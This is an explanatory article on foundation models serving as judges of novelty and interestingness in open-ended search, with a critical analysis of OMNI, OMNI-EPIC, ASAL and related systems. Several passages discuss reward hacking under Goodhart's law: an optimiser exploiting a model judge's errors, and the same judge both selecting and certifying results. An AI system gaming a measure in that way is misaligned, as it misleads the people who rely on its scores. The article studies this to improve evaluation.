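# Foundation models as judges of novelty and interestingness in open-ended search

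## Why an open-ended search needs a judge

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods for continually producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed goal. An ordinary search program, by contrast, has a target, such as the shortest route between two cities, and stops when it finds it. The products of open-ended search, which researchers call artifacts, may be images, simulated creatures, training tasks for a robot, poems, research ideas or theorems. These methods are inspired by biological evolution and human culture, which have kept producing new things for as long as they have existed.

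Most open-ended search systems run the same loop. A generator produces a candidate, often by altering something it made earlier. The program compares the candidate with an archive of the artifacts it has kept. It adds the candidate to the archive if it is different or promising enough, and discards it otherwise. The next candidates start from artifacts in the archive, so an early, unimpressive find can lead to a much better one. Researchers call such finds stepping stones.

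Comparing candidates is the hard part because random changes produce endless variations, nearly all of them worthless. Each worthless variation that enters the archive becomes a starting point for more. The search therefore needs a judge to decide which candidates are new and which of the new ones are worth building on. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly given this role to foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks.

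### Novelty and learnability

"New" and "worth having" are vague, and for a long time so was "open-ended". Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a formal definition: a system counts as open-ended for a given observer exactly when its artifacts, taken in order, meet two conditions for that observer, novelty and learnability. The observer sees the artifacts in order and uses them to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and E for the average over any chance involved. The system is novel when

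∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a still less predictable one comes after it. The system is learnable when

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability means that the more of the history an observer has seen, the better it predicts any given later artifact. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student following another laboratory's papers. Suppose the student has read ten papers and would predict the twentieth with an error of 5. Novelty requires that, with only those ten papers read, the student would predict some paper after the twentieth with an error above 5. Learnability requires that reading papers eleven to fifteen reduce the error on the twentieth below 5.

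Each condition excludes cases that the other allows. A television that shows random noise is learnable at first, while the observer works out the statistics of the noise, but after that nothing less predictable appears. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels continues to surprise the viewer, but past channels don't help predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. In the main example of Hughes and colleagues, a system designs a series of aircraft. A mouse may find every design novel but cannot grasp the principles behind any of them, so the system is not learnable for the mouse. A student of aerospace engineering is surprised by the designs and learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand all the designs and find none of them new.

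Interestingness enters the formulas through the error measure ℓ rather than as a separate term. This measure sets what the observer is trying to predict. The research student, for example, cares about a paper's method and ignores its font. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the measure in advance, without knowledge of the system, since otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and call anything open-ended. This approach moves the difficulty of deciding what is interesting more than it removes it, because somebody still has to say which features matter.

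Both conditions apply to an endless sequence, but every experiment ends, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. For AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated 3D world, they put that horizon at about one month of training, after which novelty starts to level off. Even within a horizon, the observer has to look at everything the system produces. Hughes and colleagues regard humans as the most important observers, but a person cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of candidates. The substitutes they list include language models that judge novelty and learnability.

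### Why hand-written measures fail

Before foundation models, researchers wrote the judge themselves, as a formula. The best-known example is novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe in full. The method ignores any goal and rewards a candidate for behaving unlike what came before. Its score is the average distance from the candidate x to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ, drawn from the archive and the current population:

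ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

A candidate scores high if it lies in a sparse region, and it enters the archive permanently if its score passes a threshold. Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends that lead close to the exit, and they described each robot's behaviour by its final position. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in 3 of 40, because it kept getting stuck in the dead ends.

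Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could now wander into the empty space outside, where every new direction gave a new end point and a good score but did not help the search learn about mazes. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in 2, so going back to a goal was no remedy. Novelty search did badly because robots could easily reach new end points without making progress in the maze. The number of possible behaviours does not seem to be the cause, since performance in the walled maze did not drop significantly when Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), the most challenging aspect of novelty search is describing behaviours so that a program can compare them,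 and the method "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

A second family of formulas measures learning. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defined the interestingness of data as the speed at which an observer gets better at compressing it. On this account, a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring, because the observer can already predict the room perfectly and can never learn to predict the noise.

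*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this idea to choose tasks. Its agent had to obtain any of 107 items on request in the video game Minecraft. The paper defines learning progress as the recent change in the agent's probability of success at a task, and measures it as the difference between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the success rate. Choosing tasks with a middling success rate is a more obvious method, but it works poorly when chance limits that rate. If the agent starts in a jungle 20% of the time, it can fetch jungle wood at most 20% of the time, however well it has learned to do so. After training that followed learning progress, with a bonus for items it could not yet obtain reliably, the agent could obtain 82 items more than 5% of the time each, compared with 17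 after training on randomly drawn tasks without the bonus.

A program can use learning progress to find tasks the agent can learn now, but not to judge which are worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. Once the agent masters one arrangement, its progress on that task falls to zero, but it can always make new progress by learning a slightly different arrangement.

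Zhang and colleagues see such failures as instances of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. In the maze, ending up somewhere new was a good sign of navigating skill only as long as walls blocked the easy ways of getting there. The law also applies to a search that maximises a model's score. Machine learning researchers usually call the result reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without having the quality it was meant to capture. The case for a model judge is that it may be harder than a formula to satisfy with trivia, which is an empirical claim.

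### Three forms of judge and two roles

People constantly write about what they find fascinating or dull, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained on enough of that writing has absorbed human notions of interestingness. Researchers use this supposed knowledge in three ways.

One way to use a foundation model as a judge is to keep novelty search's distance calculation but replace the hand-made description of behaviour. The model turns each artifact into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together, and a program scores the artifact by its distance from earlier ones. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) use this method to search for lifelike simulations in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. They write that the representation "embodies the observer", meaning that whatever the model places far apart counts as different.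 They also repeat an old caution that all interesting things are novel but not all novel things are interesting, and distance alone measures only novelty.

To get a prompted verdict, the program shows a language model the candidate, usually with some earlier artifacts, and asks whether it is interesting. The model either scores one artifact at a time (pointwise) or chooses between two (pairwise). *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tests both methods on research ideas. A verdict can reflect worth as well as difference, but it also depends on the wording of the question.

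In the third form, the generator does the judging. The program shows a language model what the archive contains and asks it to propose only things that would be interesting next. This avoids a separate judging step, but it leaves no record of what the model passed over, so there is little to compare with human choices. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that invents training tasks for simulated robots, combines this form with a second step in which a model is prompted to judge each finished proposal. The researchers argue that this helps because the generator can read only part of the archive at once, and because evaluating is often easier for a model than generating. They compare the two steps to the way researchers take inspiration from a few papers, then check the wider literature once they have an idea.

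All three forms of judge can either select during the search or measure how well the run went afterward. A judge that selects determines what enters the archive and so what comes later. Hughes and colleagues call a judge in this role a proxy observer, because it steers the system on behalf of the true observer outside. A biased judge sends the search in the wrong direction if it is selecting, and misreports where the search went if it is measuring. If one model does both jobs, its measurements can hide its selection errors, since a search that has learned to produce what the model favors will also score well when that model evaluates the run.

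### Checking a judge against people

The usual test gives people and the model the same artifacts and compares their answers. For example, two people might rank five aircraft designs and each keep their top two, while a model scores the same designs out of ten.

| Design | First person's rank | Second person's rank | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 |
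| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Percentage agreement is the share of designs on which two decisions match. Both people keep A and B, and the judge's top two are A and C. The judge agrees with them on A, D and E, or 60% of the designs. But a judge that rejected all five would also reach 60%, because both people rejected C, D and E.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem. It is the probability that the judge ranks a random chosen item above a random unchosen one, with ties counting half. The table has six such pairs, and the judge ranks five correctly, missing only B against C, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A judge that gave every design the same score would get 0.5, the same as random guessing.

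Rank correlation compares whole orderings. Spearman's version runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The judge's correlation is 0.9 with the first person and 0.5 with the second, an average of 0.7. The two people correlate with each other at 0.8, so on average the judge agrees with them somewhat less well than they agree with each other.

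A judge's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with each other. People often disagree on questions of taste and novelty, and no judge can match two people who contradict each other. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites an automated paper reviewer whose scores correlated with human scores at 0.42, about the same as the 0.41 correlation between human reviewers.

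The human judgments used as a standard for models also need care, because measured agreement between people depends partly on the answer scale. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), two annotators gave exactly the same rating on a five-point quality scale 65% of the time, or 80% if ratings one point apart also count as agreement. Ties can distort the measure more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of machine-generated research ideas, two people comparing ideas for clarity never preferred opposite ideas, but they gave the same answer only 20% of the time because one of them declared far more ties. Researchers may also discard the hard cases. The agreement score in *NovBench* (2026), a test of how well models assess the novelty of papers, leaves out every sample on which the annotators reached no strict majority. Agreement among models cannot replace agreement with people. The three model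 judges in *AlienBench* (2026), which scores descriptions of invented creatures, reached 0.913 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, but three models that make the same errors could score as high.

Comparing a model judge with an average of human rankings can make it look better relative to individual people than it is. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), five people ranked 30 solutions to practical problems by novelty. One annotator's ranking correlated with each of the other four at between 0.34 and 0.57, while the model judge's ranking correlated with the average of all five at 0.80. The model was not necessarily the better judge, because an average cancels out individual quirks and is easier to match than any one person's ranking. If 0.49, the mean of those four figures, were typical of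 every pair, a sixth similar person's ranking should correlate with the five-person average at about 0.64. The model's correlation is still higher, but the gap is half as large as it first appeared, and with only 30 items the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 extends down to roughly 0.6.

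## OMNI and OMNI-EPIC: language models choosing what an agent learns next

The use of language models as judges of interestingness in open-ended learning began with OMNI, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023. OMNI chooses training tasks for an agent that learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. A single agent can practise hundreds of tasks because each attempt starts with a description of what to do, but at any given moment most of those tasks are a poor use of training time. A formula based on learning progress filters out tasks that are too easy or too hard for the agent. A language model, which the researchers call the model of interestingness, filters out tasks that the agent could learn but that would add little to its skills.

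### How OMNI picks a task

The formula extends the learning-progress method that Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues used in Minecraft. At regular intervals, the program tests the agent on every task and corrects each success rate for luck. If the agent succeeds at rate s, and an agent acting at random succeeds at rate r, the corrected rate is (s − r)/(1 − r). For example, if the agent succeeds at a task 40% of the time and a random agent succeeds 20% of the time, the corrected rate is 0.25.

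The program keeps a fast and a slow moving average of this corrected rate and passes both through the function

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two results. The function stretches differences at the low end of the scale, so a rise from 0 to 10% counts as 0.5, while a rise from 80% to 90% counts as about 0.015. Tasks the agent is only starting to learn therefore get the most practice. Because the difference is absolute, a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. A last step converts learning progress into sampling weights, which set how often the agent practises each task.

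The language model then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones. The program first puts the task at which the agent succeeds most often into the interesting set. It then prompts the model to pick the interesting tasks from those remaining, given that the agent can already do this one well. The tasks that the model doesn't pick go into the boring set. The program repeats these steps on the tasks that the model did pick until every task is sorted. Finally, it multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

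Suppose there are four tasks, with invented success rates and weights. "Collect wood" goes into the interesting set first, and the model rejects "collect 2 wood" as too similar. "Place table" now has the highest success rate of the unsorted tasks, so it is added next. "Make wood pickaxe" is added last because the model does not reject it.

| Task | Success rate | Weight from learning progress | Verdict | Weight after verdict | Final share of practice |
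|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 90% | 0.10 | Interesting | 0.10 | 16.7% |
| Collect 2 wood | 60% | 0.40 | Boring | 0.0004 | 0.07% |
| Place table | 30% | 0.30 | Interesting | 0.30 | 50.0% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 5% | 0.20 | Interesting | 0.20 | 33.3% |

Based on learning progress alone, the agent would spend 40% of its practice collecting a second piece of wood. After the language model's judgment, it almost never practises that task, and the other three tasks share the time in their original proportions.

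In this procedure, the model can only reject tasks it finds redundant with one already in the set. All other tasks count as interesting, and the first is added without being judged. The model therefore mostly tests whether a task differs meaningfully from known skills, which is closer to judging novelty than worth. It never has to decide which of two very different skills is better to learn.

### The Crafter and BabyAI experiments

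Zhang and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They removed the survival parts of the game, such as finding food and fighting enemies, and designated the 15 remaining tasks as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that represented challenges far beyond the agent's ability. The program recorded a success rate of zero on those 1,023 tasks whatever the agent did.

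The researchers compared OMNI with learning progress alone and with uniform sampling, which gives every task the same chance of being chosen. They trained an agent with each method for 100 million time steps and repeated this with 10 random seeds. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The figures are medians across the runs.

| Method | Tasks learned, out of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
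|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Most of the improvement over uniform sampling came from learning progress, which steers the agent away from the impossible tasks. The last two rows show what the language model added. The number of interesting tasks learned rose from 9 to 14, which is unsurprising because the agent spent far more time on them. The increase in the total is more informative, because it includes boring tasks. Subtracting the medians suggests that OMNI's agent learned about 68 of these and the learning-progress agent about 46, even though OMNI had cut their weight a thousandfold. Presumably an agent that is good at collecting one piece of wood needs little extra practice to collect several. The language model's judgments seem to have directed practice to skills that carried over to other tasks,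 and this benefit doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which tasks are interesting.

OMNI used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, as its judge in Crafter, and the later GPT-4 in a second environment, BabyAI. BabyAI is a grid of small rooms in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". The researchers chained up to five instructions into each task, which gave 1,364 tasks. The agent learned 1 task with uniform sampling, 4 with learning progress and 8 with OMNI. BabyAI was so hard that average success stayed below 1% for all three methods, but the differences between them were statistically significant.

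### What the oracle comparison measured

These results show that the verdicts helped the agent. To find out how accurate the verdicts were, Zhang and colleagues built an "oracle", a hand-made list that takes the language model's place in the algorithm. The Crafter oracle gives full weight to the 15 designated tasks and multiplies the weight of every other task by 0.001. The BabyAI oracle works the same way but gives full weight to tasks with a single instruction. Agents trained with the language model did about as well as agents trained with the oracle, and only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference. The researchers concluded that foundation models can capture key aspects of what humans typically find interesting.

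However, the humans in this comparison were the researchers, who wrote the oracle's list themselves, so it measures agreement with the designers of the experiment. It is also indirect, because it compares how well the agents learned rather than the individual verdicts. Two judges could disagree on many tasks and still produce equally capable agents.

The prompts also contained much of the answer. The Crafter prompt includes three worked examples of sorting tasks. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the example labels collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting and every other task as interesting. All the boring tasks in the main test were numerical repeats of this kind. GPT-3 had to apply a rule from its prompt to new cases, which required little knowledge of what people find interesting. The BabyAI prompt likewise includes examples that label recombinations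 of mastered instructions as uninteresting.

A control experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a much simpler judge, which clustered embeddings of the task descriptions and labeled a task boring if it fell into the same cluster as one already in the interesting set. This judge did as well as GPT-3 when the boring tasks were numerical repeats. Distance between descriptions was therefore enough to produce the main Crafter result without prompting a language model for a verdict.

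GPT-3 led to significantly better results than the embedding judge only after the researchers added 105 compound tasks, each joining two of the interesting ones, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". An embedding model may place "collect wood and stone" far from "collect wood" because the sentence is longer, and "collect coal" close to it because only one word differs. For an agent that can already collect wood and stone, collecting coal is the newer skill. The published prompt has no compound examples, so these tasks are a better test of what GPT-3 itself contributed. In these shorter runs of 30 million steps, the agent learned 67 tasks with learning progress alone, 96 with GPT-3 and 101 with the oracle. Some of the differences between GPT-3 and the oracle were statistically significant.

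A third variation shows the weakness of the oracle as a standard. It added synonyms to the task list, such as "gather wood" and "harvest wood" alongside "collect wood", all with the same condition for success. Once the agent could collect wood, GPT-3 rejected the synonyms as boring. The oracle counted them as interesting, although the researchers had introduced synonyms as another kind of boring task. They reasoned that the agent had no prior knowledge of language, so it needed separate practice with each verb. The agent learned 307 tasks with GPT-3's verdicts, compared with 302 using learning progress alone and 389 with the oracle. After the researchers told GPT-3 in the prompt that the agent saw synonyms as completely different tasks, the agent learned 393 with GPT-3's verdicts.

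Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-3's original assumption as incorrect, and for training this agent it was. But most people would surely agree that gathering wood is not an interesting next step for someone who can already collect it. "Interesting" in these experiments means "useful for this agent to practise", which can differ from what a person would find interesting. When the designers noticed that GPT-3's judgements differed from theirs, they rewrote the prompt until the two matched. That is a sensible way to build a working system, but the resulting match is weak evidence that the model's judgements were like theirs to begin with.

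These experiments also did little to test whether optimization could exploit the model's errors. The list of tasks was fixed, so no part of the system was searching for tasks that the model would wrongly judge interesting. Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to such a model too, for example if a task generator is trained to produce tasks the model rates as interesting. They propose to keep correcting the model with human ratings, much as developers train chatbots on human feedback, but did not test this.

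### From choosing tasks to inventing them

A fixed list of tasks also limits how open-ended a system can be. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4 propose the tasks for an agent in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulation of a kitchen. They gave GPT-4 the tasks the agent could and could not yet do, and it suggested three new ones that should be learnable and interesting. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick anything up. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and locating the coffee machine. It also wrote a short piece of code for each task to check whether the agent had succeeded.

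OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks in this kitchen. An agent given randomly generated tasks learned 2 when learning progress guided its practice and none when tasks were sampled uniformly. The researchers attribute these low scores to most of the random tasks being too difficult. One such task combined breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and slicing bread. The comparison shows that GPT-4 proposed tasks of suitable difficulty, but it gives little information about whether they were interesting.

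OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further by having language models write the whole environment. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code". Each environment is a Python program for the physics simulator PyBullet. The program defines the objects, how they move, what earns the robot a reward and what counts as success. In principle, the language models can write an environment for any task the simulator can represent.

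Each round of OMNI-EPIC begins with a random task from the archive, which initially holds three human-written tasks. The system compares embeddings to retrieve five similar tasks that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, reads them and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting, then writes the code for it. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix the code.

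A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then decides whether the finished task is interesting. It receives the new task and the ten most similar tasks in the archive, explains its reasoning and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the system discards the task. Otherwise, it trains a simulated robot, modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, which can drive, turn and jump. The robot starts with the skills of one that has already learned a similar task. The success detector, another piece of model-written code, checks whether the robot has succeeded. If it has failed, the system may revise the environment and try again, and it stores the task as a failure if the robot still doesn't succeed.

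The archive influences what the system proposes next. In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then proposed a bridge with both. After the robot failed to get through a field of obstacles, the system created an easier version with the obstacles arranged in a grid. In a longer run of 200 rounds, Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed the robot would succeed at every task. That run started with three tasks without moving objects and branched out into kicking balls at moving targets, delivering objects and riding on platforms.

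GPT-4o's instructions make it easy for these tasks to pass, because a task needs to meet only one of five descriptions: novel compared with the old tasks, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy for the robot, or useful according to humans. A routine task that is hard for the robot meets the fourth, so GPT-4o can approve a task without finding anything new in it. In the run that Faldor and colleagues present in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected only 1. The low number of rejections could mean that the generator proposed few uninteresting tasks or that the judge was lenient.

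### What the ablations show

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two main controls, one without the archive and one without the model of interestingness. For the second, they deleted the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and skipped GPT-4o's verdict. The full system did significantly better than either control on their two main measures. Because the second control removes both uses of interestingness together, it can't show whether the separate verdict adds anything when the generator is already told to propose interesting tasks. GPT-4o rejected only one of 23 tasks in the example run, so its verdict must have had little effect there.

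In smaller ablations of other parts of the system, the robot learned only 5 tasks when the generator received random tasks from the archive instead of similar ones. When the generator received no failed tasks, it kept proposing tasks that the robot had already failed to learn, and the robot learned 7. The median success rate over 25 tasks was 63.2% when the robot started with previously learned skills and 36.8% when it started without them.

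In one ablation, the generator's prompt asked for interesting tasks but no longer mentioned learnability, and the robot learned nothing. This suggests that a language model's judgment of what is interesting is a poor guide to training unless something else limits the tasks' difficulty. But the altered prompt also added a request for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which may explain some of the failure, since cluttered environments are probably harder to learn in.

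### One judge that selects and certifies

Progress is hard to measure in a system that invents its own tasks, because there is no fixed test to score it on. Faldor and colleagues started from ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, which other researchers had proposed in 2020. A task counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agent when it is created, and if the system eventually solves it. Neither condition compares the task with earlier ones, despite the word "novel" in the name. A system could therefore raise its score indefinitely with slight variations on one task, as long as each took some learning.

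ANNECS-OMNI adds a third condition, that a foundation model must judge the task interesting compared with the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC's score on this measure kept rising for as long as the researchers could run the system, and they call this "a new high watermark" in the effort to create open-ended algorithms.

The problem with ANNECS-OMNI is that it uses the same kind of judge that chose the tasks. Suppose a run proposes 40 suitably difficult tasks, a model approves 30 of them, and the robot learns 20. ANNECS is then 20. ANNECS-OMNI counts only those of the 20 that a model rates as interesting. If that model's ratings match those of the model that approved the tasks, nearly all 20 will count, and ANNECS-OMNI will also be about 20. Both scores would be the same even if people found only 8 of the 20 interesting, because neither uses human ratings.

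OMNI-EPIC scored the same on ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that all the tasks the robot learned count as interesting. The scores would also match if ANNECS-OMNI's third condition merely repeated a test that every task had passed before training. The condition can still lower the score of the control without a model of interestingness, because no model had screened that control's tasks. Part of the full system's advantage on ANNECS-OMNI therefore comes from how the researchers built the measure.

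The original ANNECS metric gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on a judgment of interestingness. OMNI-EPIC also scored significantly higher than both controls on this metric, with five runs per method. The full system therefore produced more tasks that were suitably difficult and that the robot learned, but it remains unclear whether those tasks were more interesting.

Faldor and colleagues also measured diversity without yes-or-no verdicts. They embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, divided the resulting space into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one task. In the long runs, the full system filled more cells than either control at every grid size they tried. This makes it less likely that the system only produced variations that a lenient judge let through.

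The coverage measure also has limits. Its embeddings come from text-embedding-3-small, the OpenAI model that also selects the archived tasks for the generator and the judge to read. If that model places two tasks far apart because their code looks different, the judge may never receive them together, and the grid will count them as diverse. Like any distance measure, the grid shows only how different tasks are, not whether they are worthwhile. For the long runs, the researchers also assumed that the robot succeeded at every task. In one task they display, the robot must pick up bricks, metal scraps and planks on a construction site and carry them to the right bins. A robot that can only drive, turn and jump cannot do this as described, although the code counts touching an object as picking it up.

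The statistical support is also weaker than it looks. Faldor and colleagues did three long runs per method and report p < 0.05 on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two groups of results. With so few runs, an exact version of the test cannot give a value below 0.05, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, so the reported figure probably comes from an approximation. In the shorter runs with real training, the differences in coverage were in the same direction but not always statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the length of the runs.

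### What people checked, and the question of training data

The OMNI-EPIC paper includes a study comparing the system's success detector with the judgments of 50 human participants. Participants watched videos of the robot attempting a task, read the task's description and judged whether the robot had completed it. Their answers matched the detector's 72.7% of the time. The disagreement in more than a quarter of cases matters because the system relies on the detector to decide which tasks go into the archive as learned. Participants did not judge whether the tasks were interesting or new, so the 72.7% figure does not measure how well the model judges those qualities.

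Another objection is that the language models may only be reproducing environments from their training data, which contains plenty of video games and robotics code. Faldor and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but reply that such environments would still be useful for open-ended learning. They also believe the environments are new, because they searched online and couldn't find the same ones. They expect that longer runs could keep producing new environments indefinitely, since an archive of earlier discoveries might lead the generator and the judge beyond anything in human data. They leave this to future work.

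Open-endedness always depends on the observer. Their first point is strong if the observer is the robot, for which a level copied from an old video game is as new as any other, but weaker if the observer is a person who knows those games. The online search rules out exact copies, but a new combination of familiar parts, such as a bridge with gaps and moving segments, would easily pass it. The evidence so far on the prediction about longer runs comes from runs with training that covered only about two dozen tasks each, and from 200 rounds without training.

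### Later systems

Later systems have applied the same kind of filter outside robotics. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses it to find out what language models can do. One model, the scientist, invents small tests for another model, the subject, such as logic puzzles, legal questions or requests for a poem. The system retrieves the five most similar tests from its archive and has GPT-4o judge whether the new one is "interestingly new". The archive is the end result, a map of the subject's strengths and weaknesses, whereas OMNI-EPIC used its archive to train robots.

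With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 1,330 of 5,000 rounds produced a test that passed the filter. About 20% of new proposals were still passing at the end of the run, which Lu and colleagues took as a sign that the system had more to discover. As with ANNECS-OMNI, the evidence for continued novelty comes from the same model that does the selecting. A judge that is shown only five earlier tests and applies a loose standard would also keep accepting a steady share.

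The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge for every scientist so that results would be comparable. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was the scientist, the same judge accepted 2,873 tests, more than twice as many. Lu and colleagues describe Sonnet's tests as more creative and interdisciplinary, but many share a theme. Of the 46 clusters into which they group these tests, nine have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music, quantum-inspired narrative and quantum-inspired linguistics. Those nine hold 633 tests, more than a fifth of all that passed. Each combination may differ enough from its five nearest neighbours to seem new, but a person reading the archive might well see one idea applied repeatedly. If so, the filter has let through a more sophisticated form of the trivial variation that OMNI was meant to prevent.

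Lu and colleagues surveyed people about the tests from the run in which GPT-4o played both roles. Participants judged 92.2% of the tests to be clear and valid, and they largely agreed with the automatic scoring on whether the subject had answered correctly. Lu and colleagues did not ask them whether a test was interestingly new compared with the others, so neither this survey nor the OMNI-EPIC study checked the filter's judgments.

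It did include one related question, whether the subject's success or failure was surprising. The researchers had hoped to use the answers to pick out the most striking results, but participants marked about 37% of the tests as surprising, too many for that purpose. The researchers then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising. Its predictions did not consistently match their own views, since it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that they found remarkable, so they chose the examples by hand. Surprise at an answer differs from interest in a question, and the researchers give no agreement score. Still, the model did poorly on this task, which is the closest the study comes to comparing a model's judgments of what is remarkable with people's.

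*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that keeps the filter but measures success differently. The system develops a population of language models alongside a growing archive of tasks. It creates new models by merging the weights of existing ones, and a larger model writes the tasks. For each proposed task, the system retrieves the three most similar tasks from the archive, and a judge model decides whether the new one is novel enough to keep.

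Dai and colleagues test a small group of the evolved models on established benchmarks that played no part in the search, and count the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. Groups of eight scored 2.04% higher on average than a single general-purpose model with eight attempts at each question, with results for the four model families ranging from 1.04% lower to 7.04% higher. A lenient judge cannot inflate this score through its own verdicts, because the benchmarks have their own correct answers. But the score depends on the whole system, including the merging and the choice of models, so it does not measure the quality of the novelty verdicts.

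## ASAL: an image model scoring artificial life for open-endedness

OMNI and its successors judge tasks that come with written descriptions. Artificial life is the study and creation of lifelike systems, mostly in software. Its simulations usually have no such descriptions, so researchers have had to watch each one to find out whether anything interesting happens. Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) write in *From Text to Life* that the field aims both to understand life as it is, by imitating biological processes from the bottom up, and to build systems with lifelike properties from any material, or "life as it could be".

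A cellular automaton, one of the simplest such systems, is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and *Scientific American* popularised in 1970. Its cells are alive or dead, and each has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. These rules are enough to produce shapes that flash on and off and others that travel across the grid.

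Changing the numbers gives a different automaton. For each count of living neighbours from 0 to 8, a rule sets whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a living cell survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, which researchers call Life-like. Predicting a rule's behaviour from its numbers is very hard, so people have searched for good rules by hunch and trial and error.

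ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life) uses an image model instead of a person to judge simulations of artificial life. Kumar and colleagues mainly use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and captions from the internet so that a picture's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A program can therefore use CLIP to compare a picture with another picture or with a sentence.

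### Three searches

Each ASAL search covers a family of related simulations, such as the Life-like rules. The settings, written θ, determine how a simulation starts, how it changes at each step and how the program draws it. The program runs the simulation, turns some of its frames into embeddings and computes a score from them.

In a target search, the researcher types a description and the program looks for simulation settings that produce frames closely matching it. Kumar and colleagues searched for "a caterpillar" in Particle Life, a simulation of coloured particles that attract and repel one another, and found caterpillars only with at least 1,000 particles. The description can also change over time. In neural cellular automata, whose update rule is a small neural network, the prompts "one cell" and then "two cells" led to a rule that makes a cell copy itself.

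An open-endedness search has no description. It looks for a simulation that keeps producing frames unlike any of its own earlier ones. Write z(T) for the embedding of the frame at time T, and ⟨a, b⟩ for the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 for identical frames and lower for different ones. The search looks for

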